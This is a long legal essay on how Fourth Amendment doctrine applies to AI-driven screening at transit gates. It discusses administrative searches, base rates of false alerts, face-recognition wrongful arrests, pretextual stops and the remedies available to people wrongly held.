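Parking officers have long marked the tires of parked cars with chalk and come back to see whether the mark has moved. Few people thought this raised a constitutional question until *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that police had searched a car by attaching a GPS tracker to it. Under *Jones*, the government searches when it physically intrudes on someone's property to get information, even if the intrusion does not otherwise invade the owner's privacy.

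According to Justia's *Taylor v. City of Saginaw* (2021), a Michigan driver named Taylor collected several parking tickets, each issued hours after an officer had chalked her tire. She sued, and in 2019 the Sixth Circuit held that the chalking was a search. The city then defended it as an administrative search, like a housing inspection. The Sixth Circuit rejected that defence in *Taylor v. City of Saginaw* (2021). Ullendorff (2023) explains in *Verdun v. City of San Diego*, a comment on the later Ninth Circuit case, that the judges reasoned that a city can enforce parking limits without chalk and that Saginaw's scheme amounted to general crime control.

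The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Verdun v. City of San Diego* (2022), by two votes to one. San Diego had chalked tires since the 1970s, leaving a mark a few inches long. The city presented evidence that enforcing time limits frees parking spaces, so fewer drivers circle the block, double-park or take spaces meant for buses and emergency crews. According to Welty (2022), *Circuit Split! New Opinion Upholds Warrantless Tire Chalking*, photographs or plate readers could do the same job, but chalk was the cheapest and most efficient method. Judge Daniel Bress doubted that chalking was a search but assumed that it was. He then applied the two-step test from the checkpoint cases and concluded that the purpose was traffic management and the intrusion was trivial.

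Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented. He compared chalking to the general searches that the framers hated, and would have allowed searches without suspicion only for extraordinary and immediate needs, such as preventing a hijacking. He read *Edmond* as ruling out drug checkpoints because crime control was too ordinary an interest, and he considered parking even more ordinary.

Bress's argument fits precedent better. In the San Clemente case, the Supreme Court had declined to ask whether another policy would work as well, and it had allowed housing inspections, which are routine government work. It is also odd to describe enforcing parking limits as general crime control. But his approach lets a city justify screening with everyday aims, and an automated agent can serve dozens of them. The transit gates could check fares, count passengers to prevent crowding, and look for riders who have left luggage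 behind. Each aim might pass under *Verdun*, and together they would give the city a reason to watch everyone closely.

The Sixth Circuit's rule has a different weakness, because it depends on touch and so pushes parking departments towards a method that collects more information. Chalk wears off and records nothing about the driver. A city that stops chalking tires may turn to plate readers, which can store where each car was and when. Plate readers don't touch the car, and most courts so far have not treated their use as a search.

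### Riders are not a regulated industry

Blackmun's reasoning in *Burger* depends on the owner having chosen a trade, paid a fee and known the rules that came with it. Train passengers need no license, and the judges who upheld New York's subway bag searches accepted that riders keep their full expectation of privacy in their bags. If running a hotel is too ordinary to count as closely regulated, commuting certainly is too. Even if the city regulated the train company very closely, that would reduce only the company's privacy.

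The looser test might still apply where an automated agent inspects a business, and there the regularity condition gives odd results. If the police replaced their visits to junkyards with cameras that read every identification number once a minute, the cameras would make 900 inspections in 15 hours. That is about as many as ten searches a day for three months, the rate Sotomayor thought intolerable. Yet the inspections would be certain and highly regular, and no officer would choose which yard to visit.

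A regular schedule of human inspections tells the owner what to expect, and it usually implies a limit, because a mine visited four times a year is left alone on the other days. Software can inspect on a predictable schedule without ever stopping, so its regularity need not imply a limit. The *Burger* majority did not require a maximum number of inspections, and it noted that some schemes need frequent ones, but it did require limits on time, place and scope. A court could hold that a law allowing inspection at every moment contains no limit on time, even though it leaves no discretion to anyone.

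A legislature could solve the problem by limiting the number of inspections as well as setting a schedule. It might let the cameras check each yard at two randomly chosen times a week and require them to stay off otherwise. This would preserve surprise, which was the reason for inspecting without a warrant.

### Review at the gate

Prior review suits machines better because software can easily provide much of what Camara wanted to know at his door. Before asking any questions, the agent could show each rider the rule that authorizes them, what the sensors are meant to detect, what the system will store, and how to object. It could do this in any common language, no matter how busy it was.

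Hearing objections takes longer. If one rider in a thousand objected, the city would receive 1,000 objections a day. At five minutes each, they would fill a little over ten eight-hour shifts. That is far less labor than human screening, which would need hundreds of officers, but the city would have to staff the service for the rush hours.

*Patel* requires a neutral decision-maker. A transit police employee might not qualify, and a second copy of the model that closed the gate might not either, since it would probably repeat the first copy's mistakes. An agent could help by assembling the rule, the scan and the rider's objection for the reviewer, but someone who does not answer to the program should decide.

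Most riders would also answer ten seconds of questions rather than risk missing their train during a five-minute review, so the right to object would protect few of them. The right would be more useful before steps with lasting effects, such as a search of a bag, a ban from the system, or the transfer of a recording to detectives. In those cases the agent could keep the data sealed until the reviewer decided.

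Following *Camara*, a city could also seek review before the program starts by asking a judge for an area warrant covering named stations for a fixed period, based on published standards such as recent shootings there. No court seems to have approved such a warrant for screening people, and White's remark about searching a whole city for stolen goods counts against a warrant to look for evidence of crime. But a warrant for a gate that detects only weapons would let a judge examine the program's limits before a million people went through.

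### The planes over Baltimore

In a six-month trial that began in May 2020, Baltimore tested screening on a much larger scale. Planes run by a contractor, Persistent Surveillance Systems, photographed the city once a second during the day. Each picture covered about 32 square miles and showed people as blurred dots. After a homicide, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, analysts could follow the dots near the scene backward and forward in time to work out who they were. The program kept the pictures for 45 days.

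Baltimore ended its aerial surveillance program in 2021, but people who feared they appeared in the stored images still wanted a court to stop the police from using those images. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit ruled for them, 8–7. Relying on *Carpenter*, the majority reasoned that a dot that leaves the same house every morning and returns every evening can soon be linked to a person, and that such tracking exposes habits people reasonably expect to keep private. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, dissenting, thought that the people of Baltimore should decide. The governor, the mayor, business groups, university presidents and church leaders had backed the trial because of the city's murders.

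*Administrative Regulation of Programmatic Policing* (Slobogin, 2023) argues that the citywide recording program was unlawful but that the court gave the wrong reason. A warrant depends on a crime or a suspect, so police can never get one to record a whole city before anything has happened. Requiring a warrant therefore bans such programs, however well they work. Slobogin treats collecting the pictures as a separate question from using them later to trace someone, and he accepts that police may need a court order for the tracing.

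The distinction is useful, but it puts him closer to the majority than he suggests. He quotes the holding that accessing the data is a search. If police need a judge's permission for that access, the city can fly its planes and the residents keep most of the protection they won. The remaining dispute is whether anyone should control the collection itself.

### Laws and published rules instead of warrants

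Slobogin proposes treating the police like other government agencies. Administrative law, which governs how agencies make rules, would impose four requirements on any program that deliberately affects large numbers of innocent people. A legislature must authorize the program and state its purpose. The police must publish proposed rules and consider the public's comments. A court can then require them to justify the rules with evidence and reasons, which lawyers call "hard look" review. Finally, the police must apply the rules evenly. If they meet these requirements, he argues, they need neither a warrant nor probable cause.

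Baltimore met almost none of them. A city spending board approved the contract, and the police held town-hall meetings, but the City Council never voted on the program. The program's limits on collecting and keeping data were in the contract with the company, and nobody had invited formal comments on them.

Slobogin draws the content of the rules from principles of policing that he helped write for the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The institute adopted the principles in 2022. Under these principles, a written policy should state the program's scope, the harm it addresses and the people subject to it. Officers should screen everyone in the target group, a random or neutral selection of its members, or those members whom there is "a sound basis" to consider more likely to offend. Databases should have a fixed deletion period where feasible, a way to correct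 errors, and a tamper-proof record of every access.

The third way of choosing people is a serious weakness for automated screening, because a supplier will always say that its model gives a sound basis for stopping the riders with the highest scores. If courts accepted that, the model's choices would replace both individual suspicion and equal treatment. A law for the transit gates should allow only the first two ways, at least until someone outside the company has tested the model.

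Slobogin finds it absurd that federal agencies must follow these procedures to set the height of a fence around animals while police skip them for checkpoints and surveillance. He thinks the usual arguments for exempting police are weak. One is that the Fourth Amendment and criminal law already regulate the police, but they do so mainly when police act on suspicion. Another is that many departments are local and state procedure laws often do not cover cities, but New York City has its own procedure law, and nine states treat municipal police as state agencies. A third is that small departments lack experts, but they can copy the rules of large ones.

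Slobogin also finds support in the inspection cases. In 1970 the Supreme Court refused to allow a forced search of a liquor dealer's premises because Congress had authorized inspections without making rules for them. In 1981 it upheld the mine inspections partly because the law and published regulations set their frequency and standards. These cases show that detailed rules can help replace a warrant. But Slobogin's argument about people on the street requires such rules to be enough outside a regulated trade, which the cases do not establish.

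### Weak legislatures and deferential courts

Slobogin's proposal depends on legislatures that write real limits, and their record is poor. The federal Privacy Act lets an agency keep only information relevant to its purpose, but allows exemptions for agencies whose main job is enforcing criminal law. Most other laws on police data are vague about what officers may collect and how long they may keep it. Courts seldom force legislators to be more precise. Slobogin counts only two federal statutes that the Supreme Court has struck down for handing over too much power without guidance, and in 2025 the Court declined to revive that rule. He doubts that the usual general instruction to prevent crime would satisfy even this lax standard, but a legislature could meet it by adding one sentence about keeping transit safe.

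Hard look review might not help much either. Courts check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, and a city with a consultant's report can usually provide one. Judges who accepted the thin evidence for Michigan's sobriety checkpoints are unlikely to become stricter just because the police have also published a notice.

Rulemaking can also expand screening. The federal rule of October 2025 removed the age exemptions from border photography, which made the program easier to understand but also broader.

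A more basic objection is that Slobogin would give up a protection that courts already enforce, the ban on checkpoints for ordinary crime control. Suppose Indianapolis had held hearings, passed an ordinance authorizing drug checkpoints, published its evidence and stopped every car. It could then have met all four of his requirements, since the principles he relies on allow law-enforcement aims, and the ban would no longer have applied. Drivers might have defeated the ordinance at the hearings, as he would hope, but voters who fear crime often accept such measures. Tokson's idea is safer because it treats civilians' part in writing the rules as one factor in a judge's decision, so the judge can still rule against the search. The four requirements would do most good as an addition to the purpose test.

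### A file on every system

Published rules describe what a program should do, but how an AI agent behaves depends heavily on which model is running. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system that an agency uses in an official action. The dossier would document the system's purpose, which version was in use, and how the agency evaluated and monitors it. It would become part of the record that a court reviews. The proposal concerns government decisions in general, not searches specifically.

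Two further rules would accompany the dossier. A "material-model-change trigger" would identify updates that amount to changing the rule itself and therefore require a new procedure. Under "deference to audit", judges would trust an agency because it had tested its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and no longer simply for its expertise.

For the transit gates, the dossier would give a judge most of the evidence needed to establish the program's purpose, including old versions of the instructions. The trigger would cover the supplier's updates, but it would need a measurable definition of a material change, or the city could call every update minor. A workable definition might treat an update as material if it adds an alert category or holds noticeably more people than the old version on the same recorded encounters.

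The third rule is riskier because judges who defer to a good audit might accept accuracy as justification. An audit can show that a gate treats dialects alike, but not whether the city should question riders at all. The result also depends on who writes the standards, and an agency that chooses its own auditor and test will seldom fail.

Caputo also sees a danger that procedures will pile up until nobody can use them. Revising a single number in the federal limit on fine-particle pollution took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. A city that faced a similar process for each model update might keep a less accurate model for years. Caputo hopes that AI tools will help courts and the public read long records, and that agencies can reuse one evaluation for many decisions. Reusing evaluations is realistic for gates, because they all run the same software.

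### The rules now in force

No federal statute appears to set rules of this kind for screening by automated agents. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and labelled 445 of them "high-impact". They report under instructions from the White House budget office. These instructions do not bind city police, and a later administration can withdraw them. President Trump rescinded both the Biden administration's order on police reform and its order on AI at the start of his second term.

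In March 2026 the Trump administration published four pages of recommendations for AI legislation. They never mention the Fourth Amendment, as The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* points out. The administration asks Congress to override state AI laws but proposes no minimum standard for police use of AI. If Congress agreed, states that have restricted tools such as facial recognition could lose those limits without federal ones to replace them.

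State laws mostly deal with one technology at a time. California requires every police department that uses license plate readers to adopt a privacy policy stating who may use the system, for what purposes, how long the department keeps the data and with whom it shares them. The law specifies what the policy must cover but lets departments set many of the rules themselves. A similar statute for AI screening would at least require a city to put its rules in writing before screening began.

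In New York City and the nine states that treat municipal police as state agencies, a rider could already try Slobogin's argument in court. She would have to overcome the long-standing assumption that administrative procedure laws do not apply to the police. But she would not have to prove that the gate had searched or seized her, because those laws apply whenever an agency makes a general rule that affects people's rights.

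## What an automated alert justifies, and remedies for wrongful stops

Even a program with a lawful purpose and published rules will hold people who have done nothing wrong. A rider stopped at a closed gate needs to know what the city may do next because of the alert, and what remedies a court can give her if the city exceeds its authority.

### Seven or eight extra minutes

On March 27, 2012, a Nebraska police officer stopped a car after seeing it veer onto the shoulder of a highway and jerk back onto the road. He checked the driver's papers and gave him a written warning, then asked to walk his drug dog around the car. The driver, Dennys Rodriguez, refused, so the officer made him wait for a second officer. The dog alerted seven or eight minutes after the warning, and the officers found a large bag of methamphetamine.

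In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that police may not prolong a traffic stop beyond the time its purpose requires unless they have reasonable suspicion of something else. The appeals court had dismissed the delay for a dog sniff as trivial, but Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that any added time mattered. Checking a license or looking for outstanding warrants is part of the stop because it serves road safety, but a search for drugs is not. The government also argued that an officer who works fast should be able to use the time saved for other inquiries. Ginsburg rejected this because a stop may last only as long as the officer needs for its purpose. By the same reasoning, an agent that finishes its weapons scan in four seconds may not take six more to check for something else.

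At the transit gates, looking into the bag that set off the alarm is part of the purpose of the stop. A court that upheld the gates would probably treat it as one more step in a single search, as in *Hartwell*, and let a guard open the bag without separate suspicion. Once he sees that it holds only a laptop, his authority ends, and he may not keep the rider there to ask about her immigration status. To hold her for detectives before he has found anything, he needs the alert itself to supply reasonable suspicion, and to arrest her, he needs probable cause.

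### What a trained detector proves

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court considered how far police may rely on a drug dog's alert. An officer had stopped Clayton Harris for an expired license plate. Harris was nervous, had an open can of beer in his truck and refused a search. The officer's dog, Aldo, alerted at the door handle. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he did find 200 pseudoephedrine pills and 8,000 matches, both used to make methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, the same officer stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same handle, but the officer found nothing of interest.

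Florida's highest court wanted the state to produce the dog's field record, including how often he had alerted when there were no drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Elena Kagan thought field records were a poor guide, because nobody learns about the drugs a dog misses, and an apparent mistake may be a response to a lingering smell. She thought controlled tests were a better guide because the testers know where the drugs are. If a genuine organization has certified a dog after such tests, a judge may presume that the dog's alert gives probable cause to search. The defendant can contest this by questioning the handler or calling his own experts.

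Relying on controlled tests, as Kagan prefers, is risky when the detector screens everyone. Suppose testers send 100 people with guns and 100 without through a gate, and the agent flags 90 of the first group and one of the second. Then 90 of its 91 alerts, or 99%, are right. In a station where almost nobody carries a gun, nearly all of the agent's alerts will be wrong, even though its error rates have not changed. There was some reason for suspicion before Aldo alerted, because the truck's driver was already acting nervously, but the gate screens riders about whom nobody knows anything.

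### Ten thousand alerts for ninety guns

Suppose that 100 of the million daily riders at the invented transit gates, or one in 10,000, carry weapons. The agent catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The 1% is a favorable assumption, since the scanners that New York tried in its subway raised false alarms on 4.3% of scans. The agent then flags 90 armed riders, misses 10, and flags 9,999 unarmed ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people it holds has a weapon.

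| Share of unarmed riders wrongly flagged | Unarmed riders flagged per day | Armed riders flagged per day | Share of flagged riders who are armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

At the 1% error rate, the alert raises the chance that a rider is armed about ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%. That chance is still small because so few riders are armed.

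A second check can help, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a different scanner with the same error rates examined everyone the first had flagged, 81 armed riders and about 100 unarmed ones would remain, so 45% of the people still held would be armed. A second metal detector, however, will react to the same laptop. The city could also raise the threshold for an alert, but this would let more guns through. According to Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026), this trade-off is made openly in medicine. Tests for infectious diseases often accept extra false positives to avoid missing a contagious patient, and a professional then looks at each case.

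Screening of airline passengers has the same problem. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that the EU's passenger-record system would flag 500,000 innocent people a year even if it were 99.9% accurate. The paper criticizes the Court of Justice, which upheld the system on narrow terms in *Ligue des droits humains*, for relying on human reviewers to catch mistakes without considering how rare terrorists are.

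Wernick and colleagues also asked a representative sample of 1,550 adults in Finland what rate of false positives safety would justify. Their answers came to 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel. At the transit gates, 14.7% would mean about 147,000 wrong alerts a day. Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, and the respondents may have given little weight to harm that falls on other people. The survey measures tolerance for errors, and the authorities keep the real system's error rate secret. Still, the results give little reason to expect voters to force a city to choose a low error rate.

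### Whether the odds amount to suspicion

An alert that is right 0.9% of the time is very unlikely to amount to reasonable suspicion. Between 2004 and 2012, New York police carried out about 2.3 million frisks and found weapons in 1.5% of them. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge held that the city's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional. She did not treat 1.5% as a cutoff, but the gates' alerts would be right less often than those frisks were.

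The case for 8% is better. Reasonable suspicion requires much less than an even chance, and a gun on a crowded train can kill many people. But Indianapolis stopped cars at its drug checkpoints without any suspicion, and it made arrests in about nine percent of them. The Court has also refused to lower the standard for guns. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers frisked him and found it. The justices unanimously held the frisk unlawful because nothing showed that the caller had reliable knowledge of a hidden crime. An alert at 8% is a weak basis for a frisk on its own, but it could support one if the guard also saw something, such as a heavy object in the rider's waistband.

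Some alerts provide a specific fact. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy checked a truck's plate and learned that the owner's license had been revoked. The Court held, 8–1, that he could stop the truck, because owners usually drive their own vehicles. Other alerts show only that a person resembles people whom police caught before. In *Plausible Cause* (2017), Kiel Brennan-Marquez imagines an extreme case in which a tool picks out a New York apartment and officers seeking a warrant give the judge only the tool's performance rate. He argues that even a good rate is not enough, because police must be able to explain why the facts point to wrongdoing and a judge must be able to examine the explanation.

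Andrew Selbst's reply, *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (Selbst, 2017), reasonably argues that an explanation has to answer a particular question. At the gates, the questions that matter are what the sensor detected and where. If a guard knows that it detected a gun-shaped object on the rider's left side, the guard can look there and let her go if the object is an umbrella. With only a score of 0.93, the guard doesn't know what to check and the rider has no specific claim to rebut.

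What an alert justifies may also depend on what the officer wants to do. In *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine*, Abelson (2025) argues that the Supreme Court implicitly considers the degree of intrusion when deciding whether police have probable cause. If she is right, an alert that justifies opening a bag may not justify a night in jail, even though both formally require probable cause.

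### Whisper stops

The Border Patrol already uses software to pick out drivers, often far from the border. The Associated Press article *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) reports that the agency's cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, read license plates across much of the country. An algorithm flags cars whose origin, destination or route looks suspicious. Agents may then ask local police to stop a flagged car for a traffic violation. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because the violation conceals the real reason for the stop.

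In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop. Gutierrez Lugo, who delivered packages to families in Mexico, agreed to a search. The officers found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him. His employer estimates that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000.

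Under *Whren*, a real traffic violation makes such a stop lawful whatever the officer's motive. Alek Schott, whom a sheriff's deputy stopped near San Antonio in 2022, has a stronger case. Federal agents knew he had spent a night near the border, where he met a colleague for business. The deputy accused him of drifting out of his lane, but dashcam footage showed he had not, according to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops*. The deputy questioned him for ten minutes and called for a drug dog. Officers said the dog alerted, and they held him for more than an hour while they searched his truck and found nothing.

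Without a traffic violation, the deputy must rely on the agents' tip. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Court upheld a stop based on another department's wanted flyer, but said such stops are lawful only if the department that issued the flyer had reasonable suspicion itself. A judge would therefore have to examine what the Border Patrol knew, and an overnight business trip is weak grounds for suspicion because many innocent drivers make such trips.

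Nobody has published a reliable hit rate for the program. One former agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband 85% of the time once he learned which patterns to look for. A former official elsewhere knew of no successful stop based on plate patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's truck, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

The practice seems to be spreading. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) recounts that in September 2025 an officer who claimed to be with the FBI stopped a woman on a multi-state road trip and told her that her driving pattern was suspicious. Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity to choose drivers for local police to stop, according to a 404 Media investigation discussed in *probable cause* (Cushing, 2026).

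### Traits that millions share

In June 2025 immigration agents began stopping people at car washes, bus stops and other places around Los Angeles. They stopped Jason Gavidia, a US citizen, pushed him against a fence and asked which hospital he was born in. A federal judge ordered agents there not to stop people based solely on any combination of their apparent ethnicity, their speaking Spanish or accented English, the kind of place they were at, and the kind of work they did.

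In September 2025, the Supreme Court suspended that order while the government appealed (*Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*). The majority gave no reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, accepted that ethnicity alone cannot create reasonable suspicion but thought it could count alongside the other factors. He noted that about 10% of people in the Los Angeles region were in the country illegally. He described the stops as brief and said people in the country legally could go free. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two other justices, replied that the four traits describe a very large number of innocent people and that agents had used force on citizens.

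A city would cite Kavanaugh's 10% because it is close to the gates' 8%, but the comparison gives the city limited support. Kavanaugh did not treat the figure as sufficient, no other justice joined him, and he was discussing immigration enforcement, where courts have long given agents extra latitude. Sotomayor's objection applies directly to software. A model could combine accent, location and occupation into a score that looks individual, even though hundreds of thousands of people share all the traits behind it.

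In December 2025 Kavanaugh added in a footnote in another case that officers must not make immigration stops inside the country based on race or ethnicity. The same month, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., barred agents there from making immigration arrests without a warrant unless they had probable cause. The Los Angeles order concerned stops rather than arrests and remained harder to resolve.

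Agents now use automated identification on the street. According to the Daily Herald's *DHS ramps up surveillance in immigration raids, sweeping in citizens*, agents boxed in Luis Martinez's car in a Minneapolis suburb in January 2026, held a phone close to his face and asked whether he was a citizen. The scan found no match, and they let him go only when he produced his US passport. The Department of Homeland Security says its app, Mobile Fortify, uses a high match threshold. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that agents have used it in the field more than 100,000 times.

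A high threshold makes the app less likely to confuse Martinez with someone else, but it also produces more scans with no result. The department says that the app searches only some immigration data. A citizen may well not appear there. If agents treat a missing match as a reason to keep holding someone, the high threshold can prolong the detention of the people it should protect. No scan result could have justified boxing Martinez in, because under *Terry* officers need their reasons before the stop.

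### Arrests on a face match

On July 14, 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Face recognition software had picked her out of billions of photographs from the internet. She was jailed in Tennessee until October and then in Fargo until December 24, when a judge dismissed the charges. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* recounts that West Fargo's police admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's AI tools. The software's maker had said that police must corroborate its results independently.

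Such mistakes are likely because a search through billions of photographs will usually turn up someone who looks like the suspect, even if the suspect is not in the database. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

The clearest limit so far comes from *Osorio v. Kilmer*, in which Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based on nothing more than "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026, relying on Reuters). A detective in Florence, Kentucky, had identified Alain Vizcay Osorio as a check-fraud suspect, allegedly from a face match alone. Osorio was jailed, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.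 The judge also saw good reason to think that the detective would not have got a warrant if he had explained how he identified Osorio. The ruling lets the case continue, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

In Detroit, a similar suit failed. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for ten hours for a carjacking she had not committed. Judge Judith Levy called this troubling but dismissed the suit because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The carjacking victim had also picked Woodruff's photograph from a lineup, but that evidence was weaker than it looked. The software had chosen Woodruff because she resembled the woman on the video, so a witness who remembered that woman was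 likely to choose her too. Corroboration should come from a source that does not depend on appearance, such as phone records or a work schedule.

### Excluding the evidence

The usual remedy for an unlawful search is to bar prosecutors from using what the police found, which does nothing for innocent people. Of the 10,090 riders the hypothetical gates flag each day, 9,999 are unarmed, and most of them have nothing for a court to exclude.

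Guilty people often get no remedy either, because courts can admit evidence from an unlawful stop or arrest. On remand, the appeals court let prosecutors use the methamphetamine from Rodriguez's car because the officers had relied in good faith on earlier court decisions. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an Alabama officer arrested a man because a neighbouring county's computer listed a warrant that a court had withdrawn five months before. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to admit the drugs and gun the officer found, because the record-keeping mistake was isolated negligence. Chief Justice John Roberts added that the outcome might differ if police had been reckless in maintaining the system. A city whose own logs show 9,999 false alerts a day would have difficulty arguing that the next one was an isolated mistake.

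*Utah v. Strieff* (2016) matters if the gates check for warrants. An officer stopped Edward Strieff without adequate suspicion, learned that he had an outstanding traffic warrant, arrested him and found drugs. The Court held that the warrant broke the link between the unlawful stop and the search. An agent that checks every rider it wrongly holds would regularly find such warrants. But the majority stressed that nothing suggested the stop was part of systemic misconduct, and a software rule that runs at every gate is systemic.

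Defendants also need to know that an alert existed. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its plate readers. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns that a police report may omit the AI step and say only that officers "identified the suspect vehicle".

In Cleveland, a detective investigating a 2024 homicide told a judge that police had "received an identification" of Qeyeon Tolbert. The identification was a face recognition result containing several people's photographs, according to NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), which describes a brief by defence lawyers and civil liberties groups. The trial judge compared the match to an anonymous tip and threw out the evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Prosecutors appealed.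 Tolbert's lawyers could raise the issue only because they found out how the police had identified him.

### Suing for damages

A federal statute, Section 1983, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Officials usually have qualified immunity, which protects them unless earlier decisions had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The first people to sue over a stop by an AI agent could therefore lose for lack of a precedent. *Osorio* shows one way to overcome this problem. The detective argued that he had not violated clearly established law, but the judge refused him immunity at this stage. Although the software was new, the rule that police need probable cause for an arrest was already well established.

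*Baker v. McCollan* (1979) makes it harder to sue over a long detention like Lipps's. In that case, a Texas sheriff held a man for several days because the man's brother had used his name. The Supreme Court found that the detention itself did not violate the Constitution, since the police had a valid warrant and the jailers did not have to investigate every claim of innocence. It suggested that a longer detention, despite repeated protests, could violate it. Lipps was held for five months, but a plaintiff in her position does best to attack the warrant, as Osorio did.

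Suing the city avoids qualified immunity, because the Court held in *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980) that cities cannot claim the immunity their officials have. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), however, a city is liable for its own policies but not merely because it employs someone who broke the law. A private supplier may also lack qualified immunity, since the Court denied it to guards at a privately run prison in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997).

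### Federal agents

People stopped by federal agents have far less chance of compensation, because Section 1983 allows suits against people who act under state law. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue federal narcotics agents directly under the Fourth Amendment, but since 1980 it has rejected every attempt to extend such suits to a new situation. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it refused to let an innkeeper near the Canadian border sue a Border Patrol agent who had allegedly thrown him to the ground. Schott is suing the Texas county and the officers who stopped him, although the agents who asked for the stop were federal.

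The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States itself for some wrongs, including false arrest by law enforcement officers. Automation makes these suits harder in two ways. First, the Act allows false arrest claims only over the acts of officers with power to search or arrest. If TSA software keeps a gate shut and no officer decides anything, government lawyers can argue that the Act does not cover the detention. Second, the Act excludes claims based on an agency's policy judgments, and the choice of an alert threshold looks very much like one. *Martin v. United States* (2025), about an FBI raid on the wrong house, confirmed that this exclusion can defeat claims over law enforcement officers' conduct. Some appeals courts do not apply the exclusion to unconstitutional conduct, which may be a rider's best answer.

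### Ordering the program to stop

An injunction could protect everyone who passes the gates, but to get one, a plaintiff must show that she is likely to suffer the same harm again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken taillight and choked him until he passed out. The Court held, 5–4, that he could seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that police would probably choke him again. Kavanaugh relied on *Lyons* in *Vasquez Perdomo* and doubted that the plaintiffs could show agents would stop them again.

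A transit commuter can make that showing with arithmetic. If she passes through the gates 500 times a year, the agent wrongly flags 1% of unarmed riders, and each trip is independent, the chance that it will flag her at least once in a year is over 99%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 39%. If the software reacts to something lasting, such as her accent or her insulin pump, the mistake will recur much more often. Lyons lost because a human patrol's choices are hard to predict, but a fixed system's mistakes can be reproduced in a test.

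Face recognition plaintiffs are in between. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) seeks a permanent injunction for Robert Dillon, a Fort Myers man. It alleges that police wrongly arrested him after software matched him to someone who had tried to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, a city he had never visited. Dillon cannot say when police will next run a search, but the software could match him again if his photograph stays in the database.

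An injunction may still protect few people. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not issue orders that protect people other than the plaintiffs. To protect other riders, a rider would therefore need to bring a class action, as the drivers in Indianapolis did.

### When no officer made the choice

Osorio could sue a detective. His complaint alleges that the detective broke a policy of his own department, the Florence police, that treats a face match only as a lead. That policy helps Osorio against the detective but makes it harder to blame the city. Vagle fears that AI tools will help police avoid accountability, because officers defer to software they cannot explain and each person involved can then blame someone else.

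When an automated gate wrongly holds someone, the attendant can say she did not close it, and the engineer can say she only built what the city ordered. That leaves the city, which is well suited to liability under *Monell*. The city bought the agent, accepted its threshold and put it at every entrance, so a wrongful hold that results from those decisions carries out city policy. The city would answer that it never chose to hold innocent people. A plaintiff might then have to show that the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious risk, as the Court requires when a policy is lawful on its face. The first week of logs would be strong evidence of that.

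Removing the officer therefore makes a city easier to sue, but a federal agency can then call the hold a policy judgment and escape liability. If TSA and a city ran identical software at their gates, a traveller wrongly held by TSA would have the weaker claim.

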